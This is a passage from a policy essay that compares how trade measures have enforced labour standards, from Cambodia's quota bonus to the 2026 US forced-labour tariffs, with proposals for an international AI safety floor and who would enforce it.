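GSP+ owes its form to a complaint by India. In 2002 the EU was giving extra preferences to 12 countries on the ground that they were fighting drug trafficking. One was Pakistan, whose textile mills compete with India's. India at first also objected to the EU's extra preferences for labour and environmental standards, but it later limited its complaint to the drug scheme. The WTO panel read the Enabling Clause's requirement of "non-discriminatory" preferences to mean the same tariff for nearly every developing country, which would have ruled out labour incentives as well.

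In April 2004 the Appellate Body overturned that reading. It held that a rich country may favour some developing countries over others if the difference responds to a genuine development, financial or trade need, and if every country with that need gets the same treatment. The EU still lost, because it had drawn up a closed list of 12 countries and set no criteria for adding others. The judges contrasted this with the EU's labour incentive, for which any beneficiary country could apply. India had dropped its challenge to that incentive, so the judges did not have to decide whether it was lawful, and the question remains open.

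### Cambodia's quota bonus

In 1999 importing countries still limited how much clothing many exporters could sell them. That January, the United States and Cambodia signed an agreement that set such quotas for Cambodia but promised to increase them by up to 14 per cent in any year when Cambodian factories substantially complied with the country's labour law and the core standards. An extension of the agreement raised the maximum to 18 per cent.

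Cambodia had few labour inspectors and paid them badly, and nobody expected American buyers to trust their reports on whether factories complied. The ILO took on the inspections and began visits in 2001, the first time it had inspected private factories itself. The bonus went to the whole country, so a factory that mistreated its workers could free-ride on its neighbours' good behaviour. The Cambodian government dealt with this by giving export quota only to factories that let the inspectors in. The ILO told managers what was wrong, came back to check, and then published the names of factories and what they had failed to correct.

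The United States never awarded the maximum quota bonus, granting about 9 per cent in the early years and 14 per cent for 2004. By then about 270,000 people worked in the industry, several times as many as before the agreement. The ILO reported improvements in safety and in the payment of correct wages, and found little child or forced labour.

The evidence has two weaknesses. Every exporting factory had to join, so there was no similar group outside the programme for comparison. The quotas also held back China and other rivals, which would have helped Cambodia's garment industry grow with or without inspectors. Union rights improved least. In January 2004 gunmen killed Chea Vichea, the leader of the main independent garment union. The only response possible under the agreement was to reduce the next year's quota bonus, which would have affected every worker in the industry. The bonus ended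 on 1 January 2005, when the worldwide quota system expired, but the inspections continued.

### Guatemala and Korea in front of panels

Free trade agreements can come closer to a social clause by including labour commitments and a panel to judge whether they are kept. The first labour case to reach a panel under any such agreement took nine years from complaint to ruling. In April 2008 the main American union federation and six Guatemalan unions complained to the US government that Guatemala was not enforcing its own labour laws, as required by the trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. The US government asked for a panel in 2011, suspended the case while Guatemala tried to carry out an enforcement plan, revived it in 2014, and lost in June 2017.

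The panel accepted most of the facts. Guatemalan courts had ordered employers at eight workplaces to reinstate or compensate 74 dismissed workers, and the authorities had not enforced the orders. But the agreement prohibited only a "sustained or recurring" failure to enforce labour law "in a manner affecting trade". The panel held that a failure affects trade if it gives some competitive advantage to an employer engaged in that trade. It found proof of this at only one of the eight workplaces, and a single case did not count as recurring. In the 1990s, ITCILO had warned that a complainant would struggle to show lost trade.

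Winning the case would not have achieved much, because Guatemala would have faced a fine of up to $15 million a year, paid into a fund for improving its own labour enforcement, rather than trade sanctions.

In the trade agreement between the European Union and South Korea, applied since 2011, each side promised to respect the ILO's fundamental principles and to make "continued and sustained efforts" to ratify the core Conventions. Korea had still not ratified four of the eight when the EU began a dispute in December 2018. In January 2021 a panel of experts rejected Korea's argument that these promises covered only matters connected with trade. It found that Korean law broke the promise to respect the principles by keeping dismissed, unemployed and some self-employed workers out of unions, and by limiting who could hold union office. A majority of the panel thought Korea's efforts to ratify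 were slow but sufficient.

The agreement allows no sanctions in labour disputes. Korea nonetheless registered its ratification of Conventions Nos. 29, 87 and 98 in April 2021, three months after the ruling, and left out only No. 105, the other Convention on forced labour. It is unclear how much credit the EU deserves. President Moon Jae-in had promised ratification in his 2017 election campaign, and parliament had amended the union law in December 2020, two years into the dispute but before the panel reported. The EU's pressure most likely helped a willing government overcome opposition at home.

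### The rapid-response cases in Mexico

The United States applied what it had learned from its labour dispute with Guatemala when it renegotiated its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, which became the USMCA in 2020. USMCA panels must presume that a labour violation affects trade unless the accused government shows otherwise. The larger change was a "rapid response" mechanism that targets individual factories.

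Many Mexican workers were covered by contracts that their employer had signed with a friendly union they had never voted for. Under the mechanism, anyone can report to the US government that a factory denies its workers a free choice of union. If the US government finds good evidence, it asks Mexico for a review and can immediately delay the final customs settlement on that factory's goods. Mexico has 10 days to agree to the review and 45 to complete it. The two governments then agree on a plan to fix the problem. If this fails, a panel can decide the case, and the United States may raise the tariff on the factory's goods or, after repeated violations, refuse them entry.

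The first case, in May 2021, concerned a General Motors plant at Silao with about 6,000 workers, where Mexican officials had found that ballots in a vote on the union contract had been destroyed. Workers voted again that August and rejected the contract. In February 2022 they elected an independent union, which soon won a pay rise of 8.5 per cent. The United States had used the mechanism more than 30 times by early 2025, and most cases ended in a settlement that reinstated workers, gave them back pay or provided for a fresh vote. In November 2026 the Office of the United States Trade Representative announced further requests, concerning Polygroup Industrias México and Industrias FG (USTR 2026). In 2024 a panel ruled against the United States, finding that it had no jurisdiction over a case at a mine where a strike had begun in 2007, long before the agreement.

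Mexico changed its law in 2019 to guarantee secret ballots and required workers to vote on existing union contracts by 2023. They approved roughly 30,000 of about 139,000 contracts on file, and the rest lapsed, though many of those probably covered no workers. The US Congress provided $180 million to help Mexico carry out the reform. Some of the gains at individual factories are therefore due as much to Mexican law and American money as to the threat of tariffs.

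The mechanism is lopsided because Mexico can use it against an American factory only if the employer is already under an enforced order of the US labour board. In practice, nearly all cases are against factories in Mexico.

### Import bans on forced labour

The United States has banned imports made with forced labour since 1930, but for most of that time the law exempted goods that American producers could not supply in sufficient quantity. Customs officers enforced the ban seriously only after Congress removed the exemption in a 2015 law. They now issue detention orders against a named product or factory, and the importer must then show that no forced labour went into the goods.

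The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, goes further for goods from Xinjiang in western China, where the government places Uyghurs and other minorities in work programmes they cannot freely refuse. Customs officers presume that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a listed company, involves forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. Congress put the burden of proof on importers because nobody can carry out an honest audit in Xinjiang.

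By August 2026 the United States had investigated about 44,000 shipments under this law and refused nearly 27,000, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. These figures are hard to reconcile with earlier totals. *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counted 16,755 shipments by August 2025, and Troutman Pepper Locke's *High-Voltage Enforcement* (2026) put the total at just over 18,000 early in 2026. A rise in small consignments may explain part of the jump. The 16,755 shipments were worth nearly $3.7 billion, an average of about $220,000, while the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) values 17,651 shipments detained between fiscal year 2025 and April 2026 at $295 million, an average of under $17,000. The number of shipments is therefore a poor measure of how much trade the law has stopped.

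Companies' behaviour is better evidence. Vinyl flooring sold in the United States depended heavily on plastic from Xinjiang. When customs officers began detaining it in March 2023, imports fell 48 per cent from the year before, and American firms moved their orders elsewhere. The BBC tested tomato paste labelled as Italian and found Chinese tomatoes in products sold in Britain and Europe, but none in those it bought in the United States. Xinjiang's share of world capacity to make solar-grade polysilicon, the raw material of most solar panels, fell from about 41 per cent to 24.8 per cent after 2021.

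CSIS calls the law's impact "enormous", judging by its effect on companies, but reports much less about workers. Chinese solar manufacturers set up separate production lines for the American market and kept selling other panels elsewhere. In a 2023 survey, 45 per cent of companies that had had a shipment stopped had sent it on to another country. Chinese official reports suggest that state agencies made about 3 million transfers of workers in 2023, more than the year before. Nobody can interview Uyghur workers safely, so it is unclear whether the law has improved their treatment, worsened it or made no difference. CSIS has only indirect evidence of improvement. During these years China dismantled some checkpoints and ratified two ILO Conventions on forced labour, and a few companies refused to take workers from the transfer programmes.

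Enforcement also varies with the administration's interest. CSIS reports that officers stopped only 14 shipments under the Xinjiang law in July 2025. Detention orders under the older ban fell from 13 in 2020 to four or five in 2025, depending on the count. They picked up in June 2026, with orders against copper from a mine in Serbia and clothing from two factories in Jordan.

Canada promised in the USMCA to ban imports made with forced labour, but by 2 October 2026 its border agency had held 53 shipments for inspection and blocked two, one of textiles and one of seafood. Such rare enforcement gives companies little reason to trace their suppliers. The European Union's ban is due to take effect by December 2027. It covers goods made inside the EU as well as imports and exports, and the authorities must prove the forced labour themselves. These rules treat foreign and domestic producers alike,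 which should help if a government challenges the ban at the WTO. But the burden of proof makes the ban harder to use against goods from Xinjiang, where investigators cannot get the evidence.

### The American tariffs of 2026

On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the worldwide tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law. On 11 March the US Trade Representative opened investigations into excess manufacturing capacity in 16 economies, and on 12 March it opened 60 more, each into an economy whose government had allegedly failed to ban imports made with forced labour. Both sets used Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against foreign practices that the US government judges unreasonable or discriminatory.

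The investigations covered whether each government blocked imports made with forced labour, not whether the country's own factories or farms used it. On 2 June USTR found that 54 economies had no effective ban and that six more had a ban but failed to enforce it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Section 301 Tariffs Proposed Over Forced Labor Policies* lists the six as Canada, Ecuador, the EU, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan.

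On 23 July the USTR set the final duties at 10 per cent for 17 economies that had a ban, had a partial one, or had promised one in a trade deal with Washington (USTR 2026). Most of the rest pay 12.5 per cent. For the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Switzerland, the 10 or 12.5 per cent includes the ordinary tariff, so a product with a 4 per cent tariff and a 12.5 per cent rate pays an extra 8.5 per cent. The 60 economies supply 99.4 per cent of American imports. Goods already under separate national-security tariffs are exempt, as are many products that the United States cannot produce in sufficient quantity.

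The administration has a serious argument for asking other countries to adopt bans, since the American ban only diverts the trade if a shipment refused in Los Angeles can go on to Rotterdam or Vancouver. CSIS had recommended that Washington encourage partners to pass similar laws. USTR describes the United States in its fact sheet as the only country that both has such a ban and enforces it effectively.

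Critics call this a pretext for restoring the tariffs that the court had struck down. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Linking Forced Labor to Trade Competition* (2026) anticipated this within days of the announcement. It welcomed the attention to forced labour, but noted that the list included Switzerland and Norway, which have the lowest estimated rates of modern slavery in the world, and left out the Democratic Republic of the Congo, whose cobalt mines have well-documented abuses. USTR chose the 60 largest trading partners, which explains the omission, but one would choose targets for a general tariff the same way.

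The timing also supports the critics. *The Section 301 Surge Continues* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2026) reports, citing unnamed contacts, that officials began discussing these investigations after a trade court ruled against the emergency tariffs in May 2025. The later dates are public. After the Supreme Court ruling, the president put a temporary tariff on most imports under a provision that limits such duties to 150 days, and USTR announced the new tariffs when the temporary one was about to expire.

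More than 45 governments held consultations with USTR, and officials from Indonesia, Viet Nam and India appeared at its hearings, according to USTR's transcript. Canada and Japan argued that their recent efforts should count in their favour. *Governments Make Their Case Against Section 301 Forced Labor Tariffs* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2026) raised the question of what would happen if Canada passed Bill C-35, the stricter law it had introduced in June, and ended up with a better system than the American one. Canada was already at the 10 per cent tariff rate, and USTR had not said how it could get to zero. *USTR's forced-labor probe mostly China focused, raising questions in broad probe* (Dress and Budryk, 2026) reported that most of the first 400 or so written public comments were about China and South-East Asia.

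The pressure led India to ban imports made with forced labour in July and Colombia to do the same in late September. Ten governments have promised bans in trade agreements with Washington, and Mexico and Argentina renewed their commitments at a G20 meeting. Honduras, India, Jordan, Sri Lanka and Trinidad and Tobago moved on to the 10 per cent list between the June proposal and the July decision. Laura Murphy, a forced-labour researcher who advised the Biden administration, said there was "sudden movement" in countries where campaigners had argued for action for a decade. Richard Mojica, a customs lawyer in Washington, does not expect countries to repeal the new laws if the tariffs fall. Adopting a ban does not ensure enforcement, and Canada has blocked only two shipments.

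Two small importers, the spice company Burlap & Barrel and the watch dealer Collective Horology, were the first to challenge the tariffs in the US Court of International Trade. Twenty-five states joined them on 3 August with a complaint that the duties were arbitrary and beyond the president's powers, according to International Trade Insights. At a hearing on 30 September, the companies' lawyers told the judges that USTR's report did not justify the tariffs, as Law360's *Trump's Rationale On Forced Labor Tariffs Misses, CIT Told* reported. No ruling had emerged by the start of December, when law firms were still describing the duties as in force.

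USTR meanwhile finished most of its other investigations. On 25 November it found that 14 economies had unfair excess capacity in manufacturing, partly because of "inadequate labor protections", a much broader complaint than forced labour. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *USTR Proposes Additional Section 301 Tariffs On 13 Countries* (2026), USTR counted failure to protect workers' rights at home, or to share the gains of growth with workers, as one cause of overproduction. The proposed tariffs for most of the 14 range from 15 to 35 per cent. According to Steptoe's *USTR Releases Its Preliminary Determination In Its Section 301 Structural Excess Capacity* (2026), they would bring tariffs back to roughly the level of those the Supreme Court struck down. The hearing is due to begin on 25 January 2027.

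### How the 2026 tariffs fare on the four tests

The four tests of disguised protectionism are who pays for compliance, who gains from refusal, whether the sponsor treats similar cases the same way, and whether compliance brings relief.

The United States has offered training, and USTR said in September that it had brought 50 countries together to learn how to run a ban. There is no fund for workers who lose their jobs because of a ban, or for inspectors in those workers' countries. Importers pay the duty to the US Treasury, and some exporters will have to cut their prices to keep their customers.

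The gains from refusal go to American producers, who get a margin of 10 per cent or more over nearly every foreign rival, including rivals that have never used forced labour. By exempting goods that the United States cannot produce in sufficient quantity, USTR removed many of the cases in which no American firm could profit. For example, customs officers have issued a detention order on coffee over forced labour, yet National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) lists coffee among the products that the November proposals would exempt, and those exemptions largely copy the ones in the forced-labour tariffs. The exemption resembles the one that severely weakened the 1930 ban until Congress removed it, although sparing coffee drinkers a tax is reasonable. Industry groups are also among the tariffs' supporters. The Alliance for American Manufacturing urged scrutiny of any country with a Chinese-owned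 solar factory, and EconoTimes' *US trade groups back proposed tariffs on excess production* (2026) reports similar backing for the November rates.

The tariffs do worst on consistency. Norwegian goods face the same 12.5 per cent tariff as Chinese goods, and a higher one than Pakistani goods. The American ban applies only to imports, while American prisons, some of them private, make clothing and wire harnesses that enter world trade. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog doubts that conditions in these prisons meet the ILO's rules on prison labour. USTR cites those rules against other countries, although the United States has never ratified the Convention that contains them. The blog also objects that the US government ignores violations of union rights in the same supply chains, although Section 301 lists the denial of those rights as a ground for action.

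The tariff relief for adopting a ban is small and may disappear. A government that adopts one can expect its rate to fall from 12.5 to 10 per cent. The November proposals would remove even that incentive, because they set a total for both kinds of duty. India, for example, adopted its ban in July and moved to 10 per cent. Steptoe's figures imply an extra duty of up to 15 per cent on Indian goods, or up to 25 per cent in all. If USTR later rewarded India by cutting the forced-labour duty to zero, the total would not fall unless USTR also lowered the other duty.

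The charge therefore fits these tariffs far better than it fitted the unions' draft of the 1990s, which set no general tariff and would not have penalised a compliant country. The administration may also care about forced labour, and the new bans may do some good. But a duty on all of a country's goods that continues after the country has complied serves some purpose other than enforcing a labour standard. The detention orders against the two clothing factories in Jordan stop goods that officers have reason to suspect, while the July tariff also applies to Jordan's other factories, whatever their record.

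### Which designs raised standards

Results were strongest where a factory or government could gain something each year by behaving better. Cambodia's bonus could rise or fall annually, so factories always had a reason to improve further. El Salvador ratified ILO conventions to keep a trade benefit it already had. Governments also tend to concede most while still waiting for an agreement. Moonhawk Kim, a political scientist, found in 2012 that countries improved their labour protections before signing trade agreements with the United States. Mexico passed its union reform in 2019 while Congress was still considering the USMCA, and Viet Nam ratified Convention No. 98 that year while waiting for its agreement with the EU. Guatemala, by contrast, already had its agreement throughout the dispute.

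A trade reward for better labour conditions can lose its value for reasons unrelated to labour. Cambodia's bonus was a larger export quota, which was valuable because quotas limited market access, and it became worthless when the quotas expired.

Independent inspection mattered as much as the reward, and some of its effect has outlasted the quotas. Improvement slowed after the ILO stopped naming Cambodian factories in its reports in 2006, although factories mostly kept their gains, according to economists who studied its records. Compliance rose when the ILO began publishing names again in 2014, according to a 2020 study by the economist Raymond Robertson. Foreign buyers read the reports and could move their orders, so publication could cost a factory with poor conditions money without any government acting. In Guatemala, by contrast, the US government had to gather proof from court files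 and frightened workers, years after the dismissals.

Targeting a single factory made action faster and harder to dismiss as protectionism. Workers at Silao had a new vote three months after Washington's request, and car plants elsewhere in Mexico lost nothing. Any penalty for refusal also fell on the company that could end the abuse, whereas withdrawing national preferences penalises every exporter, including many with no influence over the government or the offending firm. But the approach reaches only firms that export or compete with imports, and it depends on someone being willing to risk complaining.

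Penalising companies fails when the state is responsible for the abuse. A textile company in Xinjiang can refuse workers from a government programme only if the government lets it, so the American import blacklist can bankrupt the company without changing the programme. The import ban has kept goods out of American shops, which achieves less than improving conditions for the people who made them.

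All these measures also depend on the importing country's continued attention. The ILO's inspectors still visit Cambodian factories more than twenty years after the quota bonus ended, partly because the factories and their buyers help pay for them. The American preference scheme, by contrast, lapsed because Congress did not renew it, through no fault of the exporting countries.

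## What an AI safety floor would require and who would enforce it

Like a labour standard, an AI safety floor would need a duty, someone who must carry it out, someone who checks, and a penalty for refusal. Its advocates disagree on all four, including whether the rules should bind governments or companies. Most international proposals are still researchers' drafts. The closest existing law is the European Union's AI Act, whose rules on powerful models also apply to developers outside Europe.

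### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), the most detailed plan based on trade, proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would set minimum standards and certify countries, not companies. To be certified, a government would have to write the standards into its own law and show that it can enforce them. Some international bodies already judge governments this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how countries supervise aviation, and the Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering.

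Trager and colleagues sketch one possible set of standards, under which each government would issue three kinds of licence:

- Developers would need a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing, for example 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. They would have to describe the training method, data and hardware to the regulator in advance, and they or an outside tester would assess the risks.
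- The company itself would need a licence to train models on that scale. It would have to show that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules in the past.
- Operators of large data centres, for example those with more than 1,000 specialised chips, would have to account for their chips, refuse service to unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

The home government would inspect the companies and punish breaches, and the IAIO would check that it did. Trager and colleagues chose this arrangement partly to protect secrets. An inspector who knows a frontier model well enough to judge its safety may also learn how to copy it, and a government with leading AI companies would not want rivals to gain that knowledge through an international body.

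The drawback is that the countries with the most capable models would be inspecting their own companies. Hans Blix, who ran the UN's nuclear inspectorate, compared nuclear inspections to lift inspections, and said a notice that the owner of the house had inspected the lift might be less credible than one from an outside inspector. Governments that cannot afford a regulator could ask the IAIO to inspect companies for them, as Cambodia relied on the ILO to inspect its garment factories.

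Participating states would enforce the standards by allowing the import or sale of an AI product only if every country in its supply chain had a certificate. Suppose a Brazilian company builds hospital software on a model from an uncertified country. Japan would refuse the software even if Brazil had a certificate, much as American customs officers can refuse a shirt sewn in Viet Nam from Xinjiang cotton. Participants could also stop selling AI chips and models to uncertified countries.

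Trager and colleagues would make the import ban a condition of certification. This would avoid the weakness of Article 33, which leaves each government to decide whether to act. A government that kept buying from an uncertified country could lose its own certificate, and its companies could then lose their foreign customers. Enforcement would go ahead unless governments agreed to stop it, whereas in the ILO it happens only if members act. Trager and colleagues accept that this version would be harder to launch, and that if one large market left, others might weaken it or leave too.

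GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account of the plan, suggests that a few major states could start the organisation and let others join. Trager and colleagues would consider reserving board seats for the leading AI states to persuade them to take part. The ILO's Governing Body has similarly reserved seats for states of chief industrial importance.

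### Conditions on companies

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr would put the conditions on companies instead. Their October commentary for Project Syndicate, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), addresses middle powers, countries with economic or diplomatic weight that are not superpowers. It names India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU. These governments would let developers sell in their combined markets only if they met agreed safety requirements, including mandatory testing before release and independent audits.

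Trager and colleagues' plan would certify governments, so a company in an uncertified country could not sell to participating states, however thoroughly it tested its models. LaForge and Orr's plan would set conditions for companies, which an American developer could meet even if Congress never passed an AI safety law. The first plan resembles withdrawing a whole country's tariff preferences, while the second resembles delaying the goods of one Mexican car plant. LaForge and Orr are responding to the lack of meaningful regulation in the United States, so they have good reason to choose conditions that a company can meet without the federal government's help.

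Under the proposal, the middle powers would also share testing facilities, fund safety research together, and set up common systems for reporting incidents. Shared testing would matter because if India, Japan and the EU each ran their own audit and ignored the others' results, a developer would have to pass three different tests, and a small one might stay out of all three markets.

LaForge and Orr hope that middle powers will agree on a joint agenda and set "red lines", limits that no developer may cross, ahead of the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency. Endorsing that call is a much smaller commitment than closing a market to a company whose products voters already use.

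### Stopping superintelligence

Two proposals would restrict AI development much more severely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. It is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until developers can do so safely. Governments would locate and monitor AI chips and restrict some kinds of research. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate verification. MIRI's *Summary* lists sanctions and restrictions on assets among the steps states might take to stop others from building superintelligence.

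A separate proposal, written for middle powers, starts from the assumption that the superpowers will not join at first. Its members would bar AI services from non-members and control exports of AI hardware and software to them. If an outsider pursued dangerous research, members would respond in stages fixed in advance:

1. tighter export controls
2. targeted sanctions
3. broad embargoes
4. complete economic isolation

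All members would take each step together, so the target could not easily single one out for retaliation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. Nobody proposed anything like this for labour standards, and even the unions' draft social clause went no further than trade measures.

The middle-power agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's GDP and its population. No single country meets both conditions. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output but has about 4 per cent of its people. The EU and India together would just qualify, with roughly 21 per cent of output and 23 per cent of population.

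The ILO's platform-work Convention can bind the first two countries to ratify it while most of their competitors stay out. A 20 per cent threshold instead lets a government sign early without having to confront a superpower until enough others have joined.

### International bodies without a trade sanction

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four kinds of international body. One would report on scientific knowledge, one would widen access to advanced AI, and one would do safety research. Only the fourth, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would administer something like a safety floor. It would set safety standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance, which could include audits and certificates.

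Ho and colleagues name the lack of an obvious reason to join as one of the main difficulties. They tentatively suggest that access to advanced AI might provide one. Such access would be a reward, closer to Cambodia's quota bonus than to the sanctions in the social clause. Its value would depend on how much better the shared system was than one a government could buy.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty with stronger powers of inspection. Developers who wanted to train a model using more than a set amount of computing power would have to accept audits of the model, their protection against theft, and their risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models, would oversee the audits. If the network judged the risk unacceptable, it could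 order a pause in development.

This network would have more authority than an ILO Commission of Inquiry, which can only make recommendations. But an institute in London has no legal power over a company in California, so each member would have to make the network's orders binding under its own law.

China's July 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization is less specific about safety. The organization would coordinate AI policy among governments and help developing countries get access to AI. The original proposal did not require developers to test their models, and it included no inspectors or penalties.

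*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, recommends a global system centred on the UN, with equal access to AI for all countries and a fair say for poorer ones. It also criticises export controls and technology blockades for leaving less room for cooperation. Its co-leader, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, also co-wrote Trager and colleagues' plan, which would allow such controls against uncertified countries.

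### Which models would count and what tests can show

Most proposals decide which models to regulate by counting the arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train them. Models trained with more computing tend to be more capable, and computing is fairly easy to monitor because it depends on physical chips from a small number of suppliers. Scholefield and colleagues compare the thresholds:

| Proposal or law | Training operations |
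|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty | 10²¹ |
| Bilge's draft treaty | 10²³ |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10²⁵ |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ |
| President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked | 10²⁶ |

The highest figure is 100,000 times the lowest. A floor set at 10²¹ would cover many small developers, while one set at 10²⁶ would cover only companies that can afford very large training runs.

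Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated as developers learn to do more with less computing. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If the number of operations fell that fast, then after five years a developer could match today's 10²⁵-operation model with about a three-hundredth of the computing, far below the threshold. The ILO took about five years to produce its platform-work Convention. Miotti and Wasil therefore propose that governments review the threshold at least once a year, and the researchers Heim and Koessler suggest reviews as often as every couple of months.

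Once a model is above the threshold, regulators have to decide what counts as passing. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers cannot yet design tests that are both reliable and complete. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's score, and nobody can list every way in which a model might cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute has cautioned that its evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe.

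The results are also better evidence of safety than of danger. According to Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, a model that cannot do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can may still be harmless in practice. For example, a chatbot that answers difficult biology questions may not help an amateur make a weapon.

The floor therefore needs a rule on who bears the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that policymakers must show that a model is dangerous, and he wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause. Miotti and Wasil would make developers show that it is safe. The American rule for Xinjiang goods puts the burden on importers, while the European ban on forced-labour goods puts it on the authorities. An AI floor that put the burden on developers would be easier to enforce, but it could shut out safe models if nobody yet knew how to prove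 a model safe.

### The EU's rules on general-purpose models

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by level of risk. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Act places extensive duties on high-risk systems, including documentation and monitoring. A separate part of the Act, which began to apply in August 2025, covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, regardless of how people use them.

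Companies that provide such models must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build products on them, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of this. Models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, bring further duties. Their providers must:

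- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce its systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and tampering

The Act binds any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer that trains a model in Texas and sells it in Paris has the same duties as a French competitor, and it must normally appoint a representative in the EU. A developer that sells only in Asia has no duties under the Act. The Act applies regardless of how good the home country's AI laws are, so in this respect it is much closer to LaForge and Orr's idea than to certifying countries.

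The European Commission's AI Office supervises the rules for AI models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. These powers took effect only in August 2026.

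The Act requires less than LaForge and Orr propose. Developers evaluate their own models and need no permission to release them. The Act also exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so it does little about models that a company uses only inside its own laboratories. Trager and colleagues' licences would cover development as well as release.

Military AI is also outside the Act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds similar exemptions for defence and national security in many of the other jurisdictions it covers, and notes that governments often regulate these uses through unpublished rules. Trager and colleagues also leave out military AI, because they expect arms control to be slower and harder to negotiate. If states left it out of an international floor, a government could train a dangerous model for its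 army without breaking the agreement.

### AI clauses in trade agreements

Some governments are already writing AI provisions into trade agreements. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, surveyed them in *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance*, which Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *国际AI治理，区域国家集团在中美狭缝之间先达成了共识* (2026). It argues that small groups of like-minded countries move faster than global summits, which have produced only non-binding statements, and that linking AI rules to market access would give governments a strong reason to comply.

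The Lowy Institute sees the digital economy agreement between Singapore and Australia as a template that others could extend to AI, including through the CPTPP, a trade pact among Pacific countries and the United Kingdom. The agreement contains binding rules on the flow of data, but on AI the two governments have promised only to work together. It does not require either government to test models or keep unsafe ones off the market.

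ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, is preparing a Digital Economy Framework Agreement with treaty status, which is to contain AI provisions. Three of its members, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, have also acted alone, each blocking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make deepfakes. Even without a treaty, a government that can block a chatbot can also make its return conditional on a safety test.

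The Lowy Institute warns that one large economy may dominate the drafting of regional agreements and that different blocs may adopt conflicting standards. Faveri and colleagues point out that overlapping rules give companies less opportunity to shop for the most convenient regulator, a practice that could start a race to the bottom.

Some existing trade rules could also restrict safety inspections. The USMCA generally forbids governments to demand a program's source code as a condition of sale, though regulators may still ask for it in a specific investigation or inspection. Testing only a finished model's behaviour should not conflict with the agreement, but requiring every foreign developer to hand over its code before selling probably would.

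### The proposals beside the labour precedents

The table compares these arrangements with the ILO's Conventions and with the ICFTU's draft social clause.

| Arrangement | Duty | Inspector | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO Conventions | States that ratify must apply the standard in law and practice | Committee of Experts, using reports from governments, unions and employers | Recommendations under Article 33 |
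| ICFTU's draft social clause | WTO members must observe core labour standards | Joint WTO/ILO advisory body | Trade measures, after at least three years |
| Trager and colleagues | States must license frontier models, their developers and large data centres | Home regulators check companies; the IAIO checks states | Import bans, with optional export controls |
| LaForge and Orr | Companies must have models tested before release and accept audits | Independent auditors | Loss of access to the members' markets |
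| Middle-power agreement | States must keep AI research within agreed limits | A verification system such as the one in MIRI's draft | Export controls, rising to full economic isolation; self-defence in extreme cases |
| Ho and colleagues' governance organisation | States would adopt shared safety standards | Possibly the organisation itself | None specified |
| Scholefield and colleagues' treaty | Developers above a computing threshold must accept audits | Network of AI safety institutes | Order to pause development |
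| World AI Cooperation Organization, as proposed in 2025 | Governments would cooperate on AI policy | None | None |
| EU AI Act, largest models | Companies selling in the EU must evaluate models, reduce risks and report incidents | The Commission's AI Office | Fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover (or €15 million, if higher); withdrawal from the market |
| Singapore–Australia agreement, AI provisions | Governments cooperate on AI | None | None |

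## Would an AI safety floor be called protectionism?

In the 1990s, poor exporting countries accused rich importers of protectionism over the proposed WTO social clause. An AI safety floor would probably draw that accusation first from the United States and China, because the companies it targets are mostly American and Chinese. Developing countries have so far complained mainly about who writes the safety standards and who can check them, but some designs would give them good reason to accuse rich countries of protectionism again.

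### Whom a floor would burden

The economists who opposed the social clause feared that it would take away poor countries' advantage in cheap labour. Cheap labour matters little in building frontier AI, which takes specialised chips, a lot of money and a small number of highly skilled researchers.

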